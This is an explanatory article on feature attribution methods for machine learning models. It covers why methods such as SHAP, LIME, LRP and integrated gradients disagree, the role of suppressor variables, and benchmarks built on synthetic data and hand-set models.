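# Comparing Explanation Algorithms on Data Where Every Input Matters: What Their Disagreements Show

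## Attribution methods and the reason for testing them on controlled data

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its share in the result. Engineers use these numbers to find out what a model relies on. Dozens of attribution methods exist, most of them less than fifteen years old, and two methods applied to the same prediction often rank the parts of the input differently. Researchers call this the disagreement problem. To find its causes, some of them compare the methods on small artificial datasets where they know in advance which inputs matter. The strictest of these datasets contain no irrelevant inputs.

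### One prediction, taken apart

Suppose a model predicts whether a patient has flu from three input features: sneezing, headache and fatigue, each 1 if the patient has the symptom and 0 if not. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses a similar example, but the numbers here are made up. The model is trained, meaning that a learning procedure adjusted its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fitted a set of past cases. The weights are 3 for sneezing, 2 for headache and 4 for fatigue, and the model adds up the weights of the symptoms present. A patient who sneezes and has a headache but no fatigue gets a prediction score of 3 + 2 = 5. A higher score means stronger support for flu.

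An attribution vector is a list with one number per feature. For this patient an obvious choice is (3, 2, 0), because sneezing contributed 3 points, headache 2 and fatigue none. An image classifier differs mainly in scale. Its features are pixels, and it computes a score for each class, such as "dog". It is usually a neural network, in which numbers pass through layers of simple units connected by millions of weights. A list of 50,000 pixel attributions is too long to read, so software draws them as colours over the picture, producing a saliency map, or heatmap.

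### The main families of methods

The oldest approach uses the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when one feature changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) draws the size of the gradient at each pixel as a saliency map and credits a similar technique to work from 2010. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value, so a feature at zero gets no credit. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as an estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it so that the features' scores sum to the difference between the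 outputs for the two inputs.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output score and redistributes it backward, layer by layer, to the pixels, keeping the total constant. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP by a set of constraints rather than by a single algorithm, so several rules for dividing the score qualify. Grad-CAM uses the gradients that reach the last convolutional layer of an image network, which still keeps track of position, to make a coarse map of the regions that favour a class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju and colleagues, 2016) also reports a user study in which the maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

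Other methods need only the model's outputs. Occlusion covers part of the input and records how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) does this with portions of images. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the paper with the flu example, switches off many random combinations of words or image patches and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. The linear model's weights are the attribution.

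Shapley-value methods treat the features as players who produce the score together, and credit each one with its average effect on the score over every order in which the features could be added. The rule comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on cooperative games. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made it the basis of SHAP, a framework that covers six earlier methods, including LIME and LRP.

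### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heatmap can be good in two separate senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation "plausible" if it convinces people and "faithful" if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge mistakes it for the model's real grounds, and they think this may be the worst case. By law, US creditors who turn down a loan application must send the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the rules require those reasons to match the actual basis of the model's decision. They also prove that three standard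 measures of faithfulness can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders, so requiring faithfulness doesn't settle how to check it.

People cannot tell by inspecting an explanation whether it matches the model's reasoning. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They are just as wary of testing whether people work better with explanations than without. Suppose a system highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights, because the sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, but the highlights would not reflect how the model decides.

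In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an edge detector, which uses no model or training data, over photographs. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. They then replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps at each step. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that drops negative values during backpropagation, hardly changed. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the scores became scrambled almost at once. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change.

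Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, observe that gradient-based methods naturally emphasise edges, which people notice anyway, so saliency maps tend to fit human experience whatever the network computes. They cite two studies of whether these maps help people predict a network's behaviour. One found no improvement and the other found a weak one.

Even accurate information can lead people to trust a model they shouldn't. Correll (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed online participants a model that predicted that candidates who identified as Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Participants agreed with the model more, and were more likely to rate it as unbiased, when Correll added more explanatory detail that was accurate but mostly irrelevant to fairness.

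### Four reasons why two heatmaps differ

Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients highlights the leaf as well as the insect. If another method highlighted only the insect, there would be at least four possible reasons for the difference.

An attribution method may give credit to a distractor, an input with no bearing on the right answer. *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021) reports an experiment with columns that played no part in the outcome. SHAP and the importance scores of XGBoost, a popular model made of many decision trees, gave these columns significantly more weight than single decision trees did. XGBoost's scores for them approached zero at 5,000 training examples, while SHAP's needed considerably more data. But a model trained on little data may have learned noise from a useless column,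 in which case a score above zero accurately reflects the model.

An attribution can also look wrong because the model uses something its makers did not expect. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who judged LIME by common sense would have called its output wrong, but the fault was in the data, and the model had learned it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) documents that models that make identical predictions often differ in their most important features, so accuracy does not reveal which features a model uses.

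A method's scores can also fail to reflect what the model computes. The fault may be in the method's design, as Adebayo and colleagues conclude about guided backpropagation, or in how the scores are calculated. For example, exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider the exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets, and a small sample can give a poor estimate.

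Finally, both methods may be right but measure different things. The flu model has no distractors or hidden workings, yet three methods give different answers for the same patient, all computed correctly from the same weights. Gradient times input gives (3, 2, 0). The gradient alone gives (3, 2, 4), ranking fatigue highest because acquiring that symptom would raise the score most. SHAP compares the patient with an average one. In a clinic where half the patients have each symptom, independently of the others, it gives (1.5, 1, −2), so the absence of fatigue counts against flu. These values sum to 0.5, the difference between the patient's score of 5 and the average score of 4.5.

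A single attribution method can give conflicting results when its reference input changes. Sarpong and Commey apply integrated gradients to a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. The method splits the credit evenly if the reference input has both features at 0, but gives all of it to the second feature if the reference already has the first at 1. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. *GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement as the result of two such choices, how a method removes features and how it divides up their joint effects. Conflicts caused by a faulty calculation would not count as disagreement under this definition, which is convenient for theory but doesn't help someone trying to explain why two heatmaps conflict.

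### Why real data cannot separate them

One way to check an attribution for the butterfly photograph is to blank out the leaf and see whether the score falls. If it does, the network may have been using the leaf, or the score may have fallen because the network had never seen a butterfly on a blank patch. Another check is to measure how much of the credit falls inside a box that people have drawn around the insect. This assumes that the network should ignore the surroundings, which may be part of how it recognises butterflies. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished between artifacts of altered data, flaws in the model and flaws in the method, so they turned to axioms instead. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) also notes that when a heatmap looks wrong to an expert, the error may lie in the method or in what the network learned.

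Tables of real measurements also lack correct explanations to test against. The Mushroom dataset lists the characteristics of mushrooms and whether they are poisonous, so a classifier's predictions can be checked. But *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (2021) notes that the dataset doesn't show which characteristics matter most for being poisonous, so explanations of those predictions can't be checked in the same way.

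The randomisation tests had this problem too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture. The map for a network with random weights may well highlight the digit too, so an unchanged map is weak evidence against the method. They built tasks with a known answer, using images that each held a digit and, in some cases, an added rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy, which by design was possible only by using the relevant object. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object on these images. A version with pairs of photographs gave similar maps, but the network was only about 77% accurate, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the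 correct map should show.

In these tasks we know which features determine the correct output, but the images still contain a distractor, since the digit is irrelevant to the question about the shape. If two maps differ on such an image, the distractor may be the reason. A clean dataset removes that possibility because every feature in it helps determine the correct output. A network trained on it may still ignore some features or use them in unintended ways. To rule that out, the experimenter also needs a known model, either a formula written by hand or a network whose workings somebody has checked.

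With clean data and a known model, two maps can still differ because a method is faulty or because the methods measure different things. Calculating the attributions by hand can show which. If a program returned (3, 2, 1) as gradient times input for the flu patient, it would contain a mistake, because the definition gives 0 for fatigue. If it returned (3, 2, 4) as the gradient, it would be correct, and anyone who expected (3, 2, 0) would be thinking of gradient times input. The drawback of such data is that it is less realistic. *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, which proposes a way of generating datasets with known explanations, acknowledges that they may not capture all real classification tasks.

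## What counts as an irrelevant input, and what a clean dataset removes

Researchers use at least three definitions of an irrelevant input, and a feature can be irrelevant under one of them and important under another.

Under the functional definition, a feature is irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it. The test in *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) is whether some formula that leaves the feature out gives the same output as the model for every possible input. If the flu model had an eye colour column with a weight of 0, eye colour would be irrelevant in this sense, whatever its real connection with flu.

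The statistical definition depends only on the data. A feature is irrelevant if it is independent of the target, the quantity the model is supposed to predict. Knowing that feature alone does not help anyone guess the target.

The minimal-set definition applies to a single prediction. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) look for sets of features that fix the output, meaning that if these features keep their present values, no change to the others can alter the prediction. A set is minimal if removing any one feature leaves a set that no longer fixes the output. A feature that belongs to no minimal set is irrelevant to that prediction.

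One of their example functions can be read as a lending rule that approves anyone who has an income and either savings or a guarantor. An applicant with a guarantor but no income or savings is rejected, and the missing income alone is enough to ensure this. Savings and guarantor therefore belong to no minimal set. Yet the rule depends on both, and both are correlated with approval. If half of all applicants have each attribute, independently of the others, savings raise the chance of approval from 25% to 50%. The Shapley values for the rejected applicant are −0.417 for income, −0.042 for savings and 0.083 for the guarantor.

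Huang and Marques-Silva consider scores like the last two misleading, and they prove that functions with this kind of problem exist for any number of features above two or three. Their objection depends on the minimal-set definition. An applicant who expects to find a job next month would want to know that the guarantor counts in favour.

### A suppressor, worked through

Suppose one microphone picks up a voice and the hum of a machine, and a second microphone, next to the machine, picks up only the hum. The readings are x1 = signal + noise and x2 = noise. A model that computes x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1.

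The gradient is (1, −1), so gradient times input gives (4, −3). The second microphone gets a large negative score, although its reading has no connection with the voice. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) use this pair of features as their basic illustration in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable because it has no association with the target, but a good model needs it to cancel noise in another feature.

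Changing the attribution method does not help much. Integrated gradients with a reference input of (0, 0) also gives (4, −3), because the model is linear. SHAP gives the same scores if it fills in missing features with independent draws from data that average zero. The conditional version of the Shapley value instead uses values that are typical given the known features. If signal and noise both follow a bell curve around zero with equal spread, the expected signal is 2 given x1 = 4 alone, and 1 given x2 = 3 as well. The conditional Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, so the suppressor still gets a score.

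In real data, a suppressor shares only part of its noise with the informative feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the best linear model for this case. Its weight on x2, relative to its weight on x1, is −c·s1/s2, where c is the correlation between the two features' noise and s1 and s2 are the spreads of that noise. If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in x1 has ten times the spread of the noise in x2, the model weights the uninformative x2 eight times as heavily as the informative x1.

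They also give everyday examples. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model that predicts the disease needs age to correct the reading. In photographs, a model can use background lighting in the same way.

The three definitions conflict in several ways. The Fahrenheit column in the table below is a made-up example in which the data include temperature in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, but the model uses only Celsius.

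| Feature | Model's output depends on it | Associated with the target | In a minimal set that fixes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor of an applicant without income | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fahrenheit column that the model never reads | No | Yes | No |
| Second microphone in x1 − x2 | Yes | No | Yes |

### Is the suppressor's score a mistake?

Haufe and colleagues think that, at least for the purposes people usually have in mind, an attribution method should have the statistical association property, which means that it marks a feature as important only if that feature is statistically associated with the target. According to their survey of earlier proofs, most popular methods lack this property. Kindermans and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient methods and LRP reduce to the model's weights when the model is linear, and in 2023 Wilming and colleagues extended the result to LIME,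 integrated gradients, Shapley values and others.

They argue that the scores can mislead people who read "important" as "informative about the target". A doctor who sees age highlighted, and knows that the disease has nothing to do with age, may reject a good model. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex may conclude that it discriminates, when the model could be using that column to subtract the effect of sex from some other measurement. A scientist may look for a nonexistent link between the highlighted feature and the disease. Someone who wants to change the outcome may act on a variable that doesn't affect it.

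The usual faithfulness tests remove a highly scored feature and check whether the model gets worse, so they will not detect this problem. In the microphone example, setting x2 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 4, so a method that credits the suppressor does well on the test.

The reply is that (4, −3) describes x1 − x2 correctly. If the second microphone fails and reads 0, the output does become 4, and an engineer given a score of 0 for x2 would not have expected this. Raskutti and colleagues argue that a method should be judged by the notion of irrelevance it targets, and they warn against benchmarking methods with different targets against each other. Integrated gradients targets the functional notion. It gives a score of 0 to any feature the model does not use, but this model uses x2.

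*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws a similar distinction between two kinds of Shapley values. Interventional values, which set features to new values regardless of which values usually occur together, worked better for loan applicants, who want to know why a model gave its prediction. For biological data, where the aim was to find real relationships, conditional values recovered more of the true features from a sparse model. Interventional values did better on that data when the model spread its weight over correlated features.

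Neither the conditional nor the interventional version is safe in general, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues object that the conditional version confuses association with causation, while Aas and colleagues object that the interventional version tests the model on combinations that never occur. Conditional values can also credit a feature that the model never reads, such as the Fahrenheit column. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers welcome this because it can expose a model that relies on a stand-in for a forbidden variable.

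The two sides have different changes in mind. If only the reading x2 falls from 3 to 2, the input becomes (4, 2) and the output rises to 2. If the hum itself falls from 3 to 2, both microphones register it, the input becomes (3, 2) and the output stays at 1. The model depends on x2 but not on the hum. Because of examples like this, Haufe and colleagues doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning. They also accept that people need different kinds of explanation, and that a developer who wants to delete unused columns needs to know about x2. The remaining dispute is whether a user may infer from a high score that a feature carries information about the target, and the microphone example shows that they may not.

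The statistical association property has its own problem with features that act jointly. Suppose a lamp has two switches, and flipping either one changes whether the lamp is on. If each switch is up half the time, the position of one switch gives no information about the lamp, but the two positions together determine whether it is on. A method that credited the switches would violate the property. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede that measuring features one at a time misses this kind of joint effect. So the property is a sensible requirement for features that act separately, but it cannot be required of every good explanation.

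### Benchmarks that contain irrelevant inputs

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built image datasets in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels and contains shapes like the pieces in Tetris. In three of the four tasks, the network has to tell a T from an L. In the first, the linear task, a T appears near the top left or an L near the bottom right. The second task multiplies the shape into the background instead of adding it. In the third, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. In the fourth, both shapes are always present, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match in brightness.

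The researchers set the shapes against three backgrounds: white noise, in which every pixel varies independently; noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other; and grey versions of ordinary photographs. Smoothing turns some background pixels into suppressors. A background pixel beside the T gives no information about the class by itself, but it resembles the noise underneath the T, so a network can use it to remove some of that noise from the shape.

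They made 40,000 images for each combination of task and background, and trained linear models, fully connected networks and convolutional networks. They then compared 16 attribution methods on test images that the models classified correctly. Four controls did not use the model: two edge detectors, a random map and the image itself. They measured the share of a method's total credit that fell on pixels belonging to the shapes, and how far the credit would have to move across the image to match those pixels.

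No method was best overall. Most did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, as the suppressor account predicts. On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector beat nearly every method in both the moving-shapes and matching-shapes tasks. Networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues designed partly to deal with suppressors, did well on the linear task and best of all on matching shapes. They were weaker in most other non-linear settings, especially when the shapes moved.

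The comparison between backgrounds is not perfectly controlled. The researchers adjusted the strength of the shapes until the models reached at least 80% accuracy, and only one of the four tasks, the one with matching shapes, used the same strength (0.1) on white and smoothed noise. In the multiplicative task, the strength was 0.64 on white noise and 0.04 on smoothed noise. Fainter shapes could account for some of the drop.

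Clark and colleagues score every method against the pixels that determine the class. But a network may also depend on a neighbouring pixel that it uses to remove noise, and a method that correctly identifies that pixel loses points. The benchmark therefore shows that the methods are poor at finding informative pixels. It does not measure how often they misdescribe the network, since nobody worked out what each network computed.

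In a well-known success for LRP, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that the method had highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and that the watermark appeared more often in one class than the other. This suggested that the classifier was relying on the watermark. In a second experiment, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026, *Feature salience*) tested whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

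The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three training sets. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the class. In the balanced set, half of each carried it, and in the third set, none did. The networks trained on confounded data learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that they score a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

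The researchers ran five attribution methods on the same test images with and without the watermark, and divided the average score inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, whichever dataset the network was trained on. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while the choice of confounded or balanced training data explained 2% or 3%. A person looking at the maps could therefore hardly have told which networks used the watermark as a shortcut.

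Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how conspicuous a part of the image is. Some of the credit the scores give the watermark may still be deserved, because a network trained on balanced data may use the marked pixels to subtract the watermark from the picture beneath it. The networks that had never seen a watermark dropped from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on confounded ones, so the watermark did affect them. The experiment did not independently measure how much any network relied on the watermark.

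In a follow-up, they stored the same pictures with the numbers reversed, so that 0 meant white instead of black and 1 meant black instead of white, and trained new networks, which did about as well. With Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the score of its area instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients for networks trained on confounded or balanced data. The other version of LRP and an older method called deconvolution still scored the watermark highly. A person sees the same watermark either way, so some of these scores must depend on how brightness is coded.

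### Attempts at repair

If suppressors are the problem, one solution is to convert a model's weights into scores that are closer to associations. Haufe and colleagues proposed this for linear models in 2014 under the name Pattern. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, meaning how much the two vary together. In the microphone example, the output equals the signal, which varies with x1 but not with x2, so x2 gets 0.

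PatternLocal, by Gjølbye and colleagues, extends this to non-linear models. It fits a simple linear model around one example, as LIME does, then uses real training examples near it to measure how each feature varies with the linear model's output. They tested it on a small problem with two informative features and one that carried only noise. LIME, a version of SHAP and the plain gradient all gave the noise feature substantial credit, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

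On XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat other attribution methods in the tasks with matching and moving shapes, though edge detectors did as well or better when the shapes moved over smoothed noise. The researchers tuned every method's settings by comparing its maps with the known answers on separate validation images. This makes the comparison fair, but a user with real data has no known answers to tune on. PatternLocal also needs training examples that resemble the input being explained and are aligned with it, which is more realistic for brain scans than for everyday photographs.

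Whitening instead changes the data so that the features are no longer correlated. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried five whitening transformations with 16 attribution methods on a smaller version of the XAI-TRIS images, and trained new models on the transformed data. Three of the transformations raised average scores on smoothed backgrounds nearly to those on white noise, though the gain varied widely between attribution methods.

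They also worked out the best linear model for two features, one of which is a suppressor. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with what remains after predicting it from the others, removed the suppressor completely. For the microphones, predicting x1 from x2 leaves exactly the signal, so the model no longer needs x2. But partial regression was among the least effective methods on the images, where each pixel has many neighbours, and the researchers do not expect the two-feature result to carry over. In any case, the explanation now describes a different model, so it does not help someone who wants to understand the original.

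Martin and Haufe use causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood sugar test for diabetes. Blood sugar averages 85 plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 125 is typical of both a diabetic who skipped breakfast and a healthy person who ate 100 grams. Eating more therefore makes diabetes a less likely explanation of the same reading, so ordinary Shapley values give breakfast a negative score. A careless reader could take this as evidence that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

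Their cc-Shapley values instead measure what breakfast would reveal about diabetes if someone set the blood sugar directly, which would break its link with both. Breakfast then scores zero. Unlike Pattern, the method still considers features together, so it can credit both switches of the lamp. However, the user must know what causes what.

In the microphone example, when signal and noise have the same spread, cc-Shapley gives 1.5 to x1 and 0 to the suppressor, x2. The scores no longer add up to the output of 1. All these repairs show which features are informative, but they describe the original model somewhat less faithfully.

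### With every input relevant

Now suppose an experimenter draws x1 and x2 independently and defines the correct output as x1 − x2. The best model has the same formula as before, so the input (4, 3) still gives an output of 1, and gradient times input still gives (4, −3). But x2 is no longer a suppressor, because it is now negatively correlated with the target, and neither side of the argument would call −3 a false positive. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about weights in general, that identical weights have a different meaning when the features are independent.

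Requiring every feature to help determine the correct output therefore rules out distractors but not suppressors. In the microphone example, the voice is an exact function of the two readings, so the suppressor meets this requirement. The experimenter can remove suppressors by also drawing the features independently, because one feature can help cancel noise in another only if the two are related.

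Two of the definitions are equivalent when the target is an exact function of the features and no feature is fully determined by the rest. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under these and some technical conditions, the features this function ignores are exactly those that add no information once the others are known. The lamp is still an exception to the plain statistical definition, because its switches are independent and both matter, but neither is informative alone.

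Clean data also remove the most convenient test, which is to measure the share of credit that falls on relevant pixels. If all pixels are relevant, that share is 100% for every method, and even for a random map. A clean dataset therefore cannot show whether a method tends to credit irrelevant pixels, so it cannot replace benchmarks like XAI-TRIS. The comparison has to rest on how the methods divide credit among features that all deserve some.

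Even then, a feature that matters across the dataset may not matter for a particular example. Suppose the correct output is max(x1, x2), the larger of two independent numbers. Both features are relevant because each sometimes determines the output. For the input (3, 1), however, the output is 3 and small changes to x2 don't affect it, so the gradient gives x2 a score of 0. Shapley values measured from a reference input of (0, 0) give it 0.5, the average of the 1 it adds to the output when included before x1 and the 0 it adds when included after.

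The minimal-set definition doesn't settle this either, because the minimal set depends on the range of the inputs. If both numbers can only go up to 3, then x1 = 3 fixes the output and x2 is irrelevant to this prediction. If they can go up to 10, x2 could exceed x1, so both belong to the minimal set. Calling 0 or 0.5 a mistake therefore requires first specifying which changes to x2 are being considered.

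## Making sure the model uses the inputs it was meant to use

Even on a clean dataset, a trained model may ignore some of the features. Suppose each example is a number from 000 to 999, its three digits are the features, and the correct answer is "yes" for numbers above 454. All the digits matter, because changing any of them can change the answer. Yet a model that reads only the first digit, and answers "yes" from 5 upwards, gets 955 of the 1,000 numbers right. A model that reads only the first two digits can get 995 right. An attribution method that gave the last digit a score of 0 for these models would be correct, but a benchmark that took its answers from the dataset would mark it wrong.

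### Many routes to the same accuracy

Many models can fit the same data about equally well but work differently inside, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) cite Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on the effect as their reason for building models by hand. In their view, correct attributions derived from a synthetic dataset can be trusted only if the model is hand-built too.

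In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in a benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues (2020), which used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Adebayo and colleagues took the background to be the correct attribution because their model did well on the background alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate on the animal alone.

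*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* measures how much attributions differ between models that make the same predictions. A hypothesis class is the set of functions that a type of model can represent, such as decision trees or weighted sums. The study compared four tree-based models and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, on 24 real datasets. On average, all five models predicted the same class for 68% of the test cases. For these cases, the study ranked the features by their SHAP values and compared the rankings of each pair of models, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

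In one test on census data, XGBoost and the logistic regression made the same income prediction for 200 people, but the models' three most important features differed for 99.5% of these people. XGBoost usually put marital status, relationship and occupation first, while the logistic regression put years of education, sex and age first. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have found a warning sign only in the logistic regression.

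The paper explains this by noting that trees can represent interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another, and weighted sums cannot. Other causes may contribute. SHAP explains the models' scores, which could differ even though the models agreed on the predicted class. The study also used an exact version of SHAP for trees and a sampling version for the logistic regression, and these can treat missing features differently. With LIME, which handles every model in the same way, the gap between tree pairs and mixed pairs was 0.078 on five datasets, compared with 0.261 for SHAP on all 24. The paper attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, but using the same method for every model could also explain some of it.

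A controlled test on 20 datasets compared models trained on identical data. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds ranked the features identically, while the rankings from XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369. But XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings, so the two XGBoost models were probably the same model. Neural networks do start from random weights, and their rankings correlated at only 0.552 with each other, not much above the 0.509 between neural networks and trees. Using only one type of model therefore doesn't guarantee the same explanation each time.

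### Setting the weights by hand

The most direct remedy is to build the model by hand instead of training it. Lee and colleagues pair small datasets with hand-built networks that each show one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one function. In one network, certain features add the same amount to the score of every class. This leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a method should give these features no credit. Such tests can expose faulty software, and Lee and colleagues found a discrepancy in a popular library's implementation of an attribution method.

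Setting the weights by hand settles what the model computes, but not which attribution is correct. Another of their tests represents cases like a heart rate of 0, which is very informative about a patient, and they expect a method to give that input a nonzero score. Gradient times input always fails this test, but only because of how it is defined. It multiplies the gradient by the input, so an input of 0 gets a score of 0, as the absent fatigue did in the flu example.

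Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set every weight by hand in four LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. Their tasks came from formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One network decided whether a string contained more a's than b's. Another read a string of brackets and named the closing bracket that had to come next. The other two both detected whether a string contained an a followed at some point by a b, or similarly b then c, c then d, or d then c.

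One of these two networks keeps seven running counts, such as the number of a's so far. The other imitates a finite-state machine, which stores only its current state, one of a fixed list. They give the same answer for every string, but their heatmaps are very different. In "aacb", the a's and the b matter and the c does not. For the counting network, integrated gradients credits the right symbols. For the state-machine network, the plain gradient, gradient times input and LRP all credit only the final b.

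Hao's occlusion results help explain why the Rashomon effect can persist between two models that never differ on a valid input. Hao hid a letter by replacing it with zeros, which happened to reset the state machine to its starting state, erasing what it had read. Occlusion therefore measured whether the network would classify the letters after the hidden one differently on their own. The networks agree on every string made of the four letters, but they need not agree on zeros, or on the fractions of a letter that integrated gradients feeds in along its path.

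Hao also repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring symbol until the pattern was gone. With integrated gradients, this required deleting 47.5% of the string on average for the counting network, close to the best possible 42.7%. For the state machine it required deleting 94.9%, about the same as deleting symbols at random (96.1%). Hao concludes that we should be sceptical of heatmaps, because nobody knows which kind of computation a trained network has learned. But these networks are extreme cases, because Hao pushed many of their units to the limits of their range, where gradients almost vanish. In the bracket network, the gradient-based methods gave every symbol a score of 0. Trained networks can have the same problem, though probably less severely.

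### Training on every possible input

If each digit can affect the correct class, a model that classifies all 1,000 three-digit numbers correctly must use every digit for at least some of them. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) applies this idea to small logic problems by generating every combination of inputs and requiring 100% accuracy. The designer then knows the model's classification rule without having built the model.

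The rule still does not determine the scores. One perfect model might compute the whole number, so that every digit raises its score. Another might process the first digit and stop unless it is a 4. For 912, the 2 raises the first model's score, but the second model stops at the 9 and never uses the 2.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, accept that several different sets of inputs can each be enough to establish the same class. They list all the smallest such sets and check whether a method's ranking is compatible with at least one of them. This avoids penalising a method because the model used an unexpected set. However, a method can also pass by matching a set that this particular model did not use.

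The other limit is size. There are more than 10^77 possible images of 16 × 16 black or white pixels, so nobody can train on all of them.

### Making all other information useless

For larger inputs, a designer can instead arrange the data so that only one part of each input predicts the answer. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cancer centre that prints a timestamp on its X-rays. Both the timestamp and the medical signs predict the label, so a model could learn to recognise the timestamp instead of the disease, and high accuracy would not show which one it used.

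They therefore first weaken the link between the original image content and the label by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger, and with r = 0.5 this is no better than guessing. Next they add a mark to the images that now have the positive label. Any model that does clearly better than the limit must be using the mark. In images without the mark, they also count the area where it would appear as relevant, because a model can recognise the negative class by the mark's absence.

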